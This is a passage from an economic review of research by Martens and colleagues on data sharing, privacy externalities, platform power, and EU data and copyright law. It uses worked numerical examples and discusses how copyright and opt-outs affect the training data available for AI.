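The discussion so far has covered data that firms already hold. Consumers also decide what to reveal, and their decisions depend on what happens to the data later. The 2020 paper relies on two theoretical models of this relationship, which reach different conclusions.

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, model economic growth when many firms can use the same data to become more productive. A firm may hoard its data because selling the data could help a newcomer replace it. Consumers who own their data do not have this fear, so they can sell the same information to many firms and hold back whatever they consider too private. In the model, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome and is better than control by firms.

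Martens and colleagues give a second reason for the result. When firms control the data, people worry about their privacy and supply less. A ban on sharing would address that worry but would also prevent useful re-use. Tonetti warned in the American Economic Association's summary of the research that a law which bans firms from selling the data they own would protect privacy but lose much of the benefit of re-use.

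The model helps little with disputes between businesses, which are the main concern of the JRC papers. Jones and Tonetti, in *consumers should own their data*, consider data created when consumers interact with a firm. Readings from a factory machine often have no obvious counterpart to the consumer, because the machine's maker, owner and operator can all claim a part in producing them. EU law also does not let people sell their personal data outright, and one person's data may be worth too little to justify the effort of managing its sale.

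*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for this low value. A person who shares data also reveals something about similar people. Once others have revealed most of what a platform wants to know about someone, that person has less reason to protect the rest and will sell it cheaply.

This can harm everyone who sells. Suppose Anna and Ben each value keeping a certain fact private at €10, while a platform would gain €6 from knowing it about each of them. It would be best if both facts stayed private. But Anna and Ben are alike, so data from either one reveal 80% of the fact about the other. If Anna expects Ben to share his data, she expects to lose €8 worth of privacy anyway, so it makes sense for her to sell her own data for anything above €2. Ben reasons the same way. The platform pays them a little over €4 in total and gains €12 from the data, while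 they lose €20 worth of privacy, so society is €8 worse off even though both sold willingly.

The numbers are invented, but Acemoglu and colleagues derive the general result that such markets lead to too much sharing. They also identify conditions under which closing the market would improve welfare. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a scheme in which a mediator handles the data sharing.

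The result also complicates the case for consumer control, because consumers who weigh only their own privacy will sell too much data if it reveals other people's secrets. Martens and colleagues use the model mainly to explain the "privacy paradox", the observation that people say they value privacy but do little to protect it. They suggest that people may do little because they understand that the effort is futile, but doubt that all consumers think so far ahead.

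Consumers can share too much data while firms share too little with each other. A platform can pay too little for personal data and then refuse to let anyone else use them. But if the platform could sell the data more widely, it would have a stronger reason to collect them, and the loss of privacy could grow. Martens and colleagues conclude from the two models that one cannot study re-use separately from collection, yet their own analysis of market failures then takes collection as given. That simplification matters little for machine data that reveal nothing about people, but for personal data it leaves out a loss of privacy that could outweigh the gains from re-use.

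### Platforms as aggregators and as rivals

Large online platforms combine both problems. Martens argues in the 2020 paper on platforms that society needs an intermediary to benefit from combining data from many users. A marketplace has data on all its customers' searches and purchases, which no single buyer or shop has. It can use this data to match buyers with suitable products, and better matches attract more users, who supply more data. Martens distinguishes lexicographic matching, which is like looking up a directory entry, from probabilistic matching, which predicts what a user wants. Either can make a market "tip" towards a single platform.

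The platform can also use its overview against its users, for example by ranking products to increase its own profit rather than to suit buyers. A shop with access to its own sales data would still be at a disadvantage, because the platform would see the rest of the market too. *Data Sharing and Market Power with Two-Sided Platforms* models one way this harms consumers. When a platform knows consumers' tastes more precisely, it can more easily launch its own copy of a seller's product, and its bargaining position becomes stronger. Fewer sellers may then enter the market. Consumers do not take this into account when they share data, so they share more than is efficient, even though the data improve their matches.

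Martens argues that the same pool of data creates value for users and gives the platform power over them, so any policy to limit that power has to weigh it against the value. Splitting the data among several firms, for instance, could weaken the platform but might also make its matches worse.

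## Access rules for machine learning, from exclusive control to open data

In the 2018 paper, Martens compares access regimes that range from exclusive monopolistic control to free access. Between them is monopolistic competition, in which several holders sell datasets that can partly replace each other. The Joint Research Centre's AI report of the same year discusses similar topics.

In an invented example, a dataset costs €800,000 to collect, and three AI developers value it at €900,000, €500,000 and €200,000. If a holder with exclusive control must set a single price, it earns the most by charging €500,000. Two developers buy, and the €1 million in revenue more than covers the collection cost, but the third developer has to train without the data. If the holder can set a separate price for each developer, all three buy and it earns €1.6 million. A large, varied training set may also need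 data from many such holders. By the reasoning of the 2020 paper on data sharing, this creates an anti-commons problem, because each holder can refuse access or add its own margin.

Under monopolistic competition, a rival might sell a rougher version of the data, so that nobody will pay more than €350,000 for the original. If the holder charges every buyer the same price, it can then earn at most €700,000. That is extra income for a firm that collects the data anyway, but too little to justify collecting them just for sale. A single holder can no longer prevent a developer from assembling a training set, though a developer who wants varied data must still deal with several sellers.

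If access is free, all three developers can use the data. Training sets are easiest to build this way because nobody has to negotiate. The Joint Research Centre points out that opening data can bring the holder publicity and that users may find errors in the data. But the holder earns nothing, so data that are costly to collect may never exist, even though they would be worth twice their cost.

The 2018 paper leaves open whether incomplete rights to data help society and AI. Without exclusive rights, data might be easier to share, or might be so segmented that developers struggle to combine them. Either is possible because a data holder without legal ownership has a weak claim against outsiders but can still restrict access with passwords and contracts.

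### Remedies and their weaknesses

The 2020 paper considers ways to loosen exclusive control, starting with the least intrusive. If firms want to share data but do not trust each other, a neutral intermediary can help. For example, a city may need location data from all its phone operators to manage traffic, but no operator wants the others to see its customers' records. An intermediary can analyse the records on its own server and release only the results. Martens and colleagues argue that the intermediary should receive a fixed fee, so that it has no stake in the outcome.

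Intermediaries find it harder to bring strangers together. Hitachi's data platform in Copenhagen failed because suppliers were reluctant to give up control over who re-used their data. An intermediary that earns money from the pooled data has more reason to build the pool but is no longer neutral. Contributors also have little bargaining power, because none of them can create the pool's value alone.

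If a dominant firm refuses to share data, a competition authority can sometimes compel it under the "essential facilities" doctrine. The data must be indispensable, the refusal must exclude effective competition and block a new product, and the firm must have no objective justification. Data often fail the indispensability test because substitutes exist, as the Commission found in several merger cases, including Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. The courts have also required the dominant firm to be already active in the market that the applicant wants to enter. The organisers of French horse races could refuse to supply pictures to Ladbroke for its Belgian betting shops partly because they did not compete there. This condition rules out access for uses in markets that the data holder has not entered, and the authors expect such uses to be common. They think the courts could relax both this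 condition and the indispensability test, but a case may take so long that the market has tipped by the time it ends.

Data portability lets data originators start a transfer themselves. Under the GDPR, people can move data they have provided, such as an email address, and data a service has observed, such as their search history, but not the profile a firm has inferred from them. The right does not guarantee real-time transfers. A firm that wants to build a dataset this way has to persuade people one by one, so it gets only part of the data, while the original holder keeps its copy.

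Portability can also strengthen the largest firms. Google's and Apple's operating systems run in cars of many brands, so these firms can pool data across brands, while each carmaker has only data from its own cars. Drivers may get better services but fewer competing providers. Martens and colleagues call the net effect an empirical question whose answer may vary by industry.

When data originators have no reason to act, the law can give an access right directly to the firms that want to re-use the data. EU law does this for independent garages, which can obtain maintenance information from carmakers. Deciding who should benefit is often harder. A farmer, the owner of the tractor, its manufacturer, the landowner and a firm that analyses the harvest may all claim the data from one tractor. Where some people would lose from access, Martens and his co-authors regard the choice as a political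 judgement.

### A model of sharing within and between platforms

*Towards Efficient Information Sharing in Network Markets* (Martens, Parker and colleagues, 2021) proposes an "in-situ" access right for users of online platforms. A shop, for example, could run its own software on the platform's servers instead of taking data away. It could learn which rivals' products its customers had looked at, and how those rivals' other customers behaved, without seeing anyone's identity. Ordinary portability would give the shop only the data on its own transactions.

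Their model of a single platform places three sellers on a circle with a circumference of 1. Consumers are spread evenly around it and each buys one unit. The distance between a consumer and a seller represents how poorly the product suits that consumer, at a cost of t per unit of distance. Making a unit costs c. Consumers cannot see the sellers and rely on the platform's recommendation. When the sellers are evenly spaced, each charges

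p = c + t/3

and earns a profit of t/9, and the average consumer bears a cost of t/12 from imperfect matching. Sellers without market data cannot see where their rivals are. If they land at random points, some crowd together and leave gaps elsewhere, and the average matching cost rises to t/8.

A platform that owns one of the sellers also has a reason to steer consumers towards it. Suppose the sellers are evenly spaced and the platform steers consumers on an extra tenth of the circle on each side to its own product. In the model, this product's market share rises from 33% to 43% and its profit margin from 0.33t to 0.43t, while each rival's profit falls from 0.111t to 0.094t.

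The authors conclude that in-situ access is better for welfare than portability, and also better than banning platforms from selling their own products, because a ban would leave the other sellers without market data. But this conclusion relies on treating in-situ access as full information, although they say elsewhere that the right would give only a partial view. Even spacing between sellers is also best for consumers, but the model gives informed sellers no reason to choose it. A seller's profit depends on the sum of its distances to its two neighbours, so if it moves 0.1 closer to one, and therefore 0.1 further from the other, its profit stays the same.

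In a model of platform competition, two platforms sit at opposite ends of a line of consumers. Platform A has more data and therefore a better service. Suppose, for example, that A attracts the nearest 60% of consumers and B the nearest 20%, and let ν be the value to a seller of reaching everyone. A can charge sellers 0.6ν and B can charge 0.2ν, which leaves sellers with no gain. If shared data make B's service as good as A's, B also attracts 60%. The middle 20% then use both platforms, and each platform can charge only for the 40% of consumers whom the other does not reach. Sellers still pay 0.8ν in total, but they now reach all consumers instead of 80%.

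This result holds only if the shared data improve B's service enough and B gains more than A loses. The model leaves out the cost of collecting data, so it cannot show whether platforms would collect less if they had to share it.

### Objections to mandated access

One objection is that governments should leave data access to the market unless someone has shown that the market fails. The 2020 paper accepts this principle and also warns that regulation can fail. Its examples of market failure are plausible, but they don't show how much welfare is lost. The paper's best reply is that waiting for proof can also do harm, because it is hard to reopen a market once it has tipped.

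The papers partly agree with another objection, that the lack of a common data language matters more than the lack of access. They treat incompatible formats as a source of market failure and criticise the GDPR's portability right on this ground. But a common format is not enough on its own. Martens's January 2025 policy brief describes a plan for a European pool of farm data that prescribed standard formats and transfer protocols but left farmers with exclusive control. He argues that nobody would have an incentive to use the standards under this plan.

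Critics dispute that data keep competitors out of generative AI. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) calls such concerns unjustified and overstated, and warns that pre-emptive antitrust action could harm innovation. The US Federal Trade Commission has taken the opposite view, arguing that the rising importance of AI may further lock in the dominance of large technology firms. ICLE, a law and economics centre, quotes and disputes the Commission's comments. The 2020 paper suggests a way to narrow the disagreement by asking whether a newcomer can find a close substitute for the data. Unlike public web pages, the records of what people type into a particular search engine are not open to many developers.

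### EU data law by the same criteria

The January 2025 brief judges EU laws by whether they help people reuse and merge data and whether they reduce transaction costs. It reaches firmer conclusions than the JRC papers.

| Law | What it opens up | Martens's main criticism | His proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Users of connected devices get their data free and in real time, and can pass them on | Manufacturers can charge the firms that receive the data | Abolish these charges and include data from services |
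| Digital Markets Act | Users of the largest platforms get their own data, and rival search engines can buy search data | Users do not see the wider market, and one-way sharing may fragment search data | Widen access, and have search engines share with each other |
| European Health Data Space | Health data move between providers, and researchers can use pooled data | Few, as he considers it almost ideal | Use it as a model for other industries |
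| AI Act | Nothing directly, but it affects the supply of training data | Copyright rules restrict training | Reduce copyright protection for training |

Under the Data Act, the owner of a connected machine may pay for the same data twice, once in the price of the machine and again when a repair firm passes on the manufacturer's charge for the data. Martens argues that this makes the manufacturer close to an owner of the data. The Act also forbids recipients to use the data to design a competing product, and bars the largest platforms from receiving it. Martens wants to lift these restrictions because they prevent useful combinations, such as linking home appliances to a phone. But the bar on large platforms also guards against a danger described in the 2020 paper, that portability may give the largest firms even more data. The Data Act did not yet apply when he wrote the brief, so he had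 no evidence on which effect was larger.

His proposal that search engines share data with each other involves a similar trade-off. It would keep the pool of search data together but also give the largest engine its rivals' data.

The Health Data Space charges researchers only the marginal cost of access and processing. This pricing suits patient records, which clinics keep anyway. It would work less well in industries where firms have to invest in collecting data, because it does not help them recover that investment.

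The Commission has since proposed a Digital Omnibus that would merge three other data laws into the Data Act and amend the GDPR, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. According to his Bruegel page, Martens argued in December 2025 that the plans create new inconsistencies and fall far short of transformative reform.

Trade secret protection and the rules on switching between cloud services are especially relevant to businesses, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The proposed Digital Omnibus amendments to the Data Act would make it easier for data holders to refuse access if it might expose trade secrets to entities connected to countries with weak legal protection, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. A draft opinion from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee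 (2026) would keep refusal as a last resort, after technical, organisational and contractual safeguards. By Martens's criteria, making refusal easier would move the Data Act back towards exclusive control.

The Council of the EU (2026) reports that by June 2026 it had worked through five compromise texts and was still discussing trade secrets. It was also considering an automated consent signal for cookies, which resembles Martens's proposal for machine-readable consent notices. Lawmakers separately agreed to change the AI Act to let firms process personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

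### Web text and copyright

Large language models fit the 2018 analysis in several respects. Text is non-rival, and models generally improve with more of it. Developers have also had nearly free access to it, since most of their training data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Martens's brief describes this access as shrinking. EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining, and he cites a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues as showing that such opt-outs had reduced the text available for training by 20–25% or more. This is a step towards the segmented data landscape that Martens warned of in the 2018 paper.

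The legal position, however, is almost the reverse of the one in that paper. A carmaker has no general ownership right in its sensor data but can keep the data on its own servers, whereas a newspaper owns the copyright in its articles but cannot easily stop software from copying them once they are online. An opt-out may not help much either, because a Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that commercial developers could get round it by using a dataset that a non-commercial body had compiled and published on non-commercial terms.

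The incentives also differ, because a car produces sensor readings whether or not anyone buys them, while many writers and publishers depend on income from their work. Martens's 2018 argument that costly data need exclusive rights therefore applies more strongly to books and journalism than to most machine data. In the brief he nevertheless favours weaker copyright for AI training, because the benefits of AI models spread through the economy. He also argues that training on public social media posts does not harm the people who wrote them, as long as the model does not reproduce the posts. He does not account for the externality in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which one person's data reveal something about others.

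In Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), Martens expected that changes to the copyright requirements in the AI Act's code of practice would keep AI growing for the time being but create new problems. In *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), Cooper, Martens and colleagues note that national rules on scraping differ and that developers disclose little about their sources.

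The EU was reconsidering these rules in 2026. In March, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, according to ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026). ITIF opposes broad mandatory licensing of training data and would rather target outputs that copy or replace protected works. An industry-commissioned study estimated that tougher rules could put up to €600 billion in value at risk each year (Preiss, *Tech group warns EU copyright overhaul could put €600bn in AI value*, 2026), while creators are demanding more control over their work.

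A December 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee also used total welfare as its measure but reached a different conclusion from Martens. According to a summary by the trade body CEPIC, *Copyright & AI* (2026), the study found that creators produce less when they expect AI firms to use their work without paying, and that statutory licensing is better for welfare than broad copyright exceptions. A statutory licence lies between exclusive control and free access because it lets developers use works at a price set by law. Developers would not have to negotiate with every rights holder, but a public body would have to find the right price. The 2020 paper warns that this can be difficult. It cites the US rules that made telephone companies share their networks at a fixed price, which led to strategic behaviour and underinvestment.
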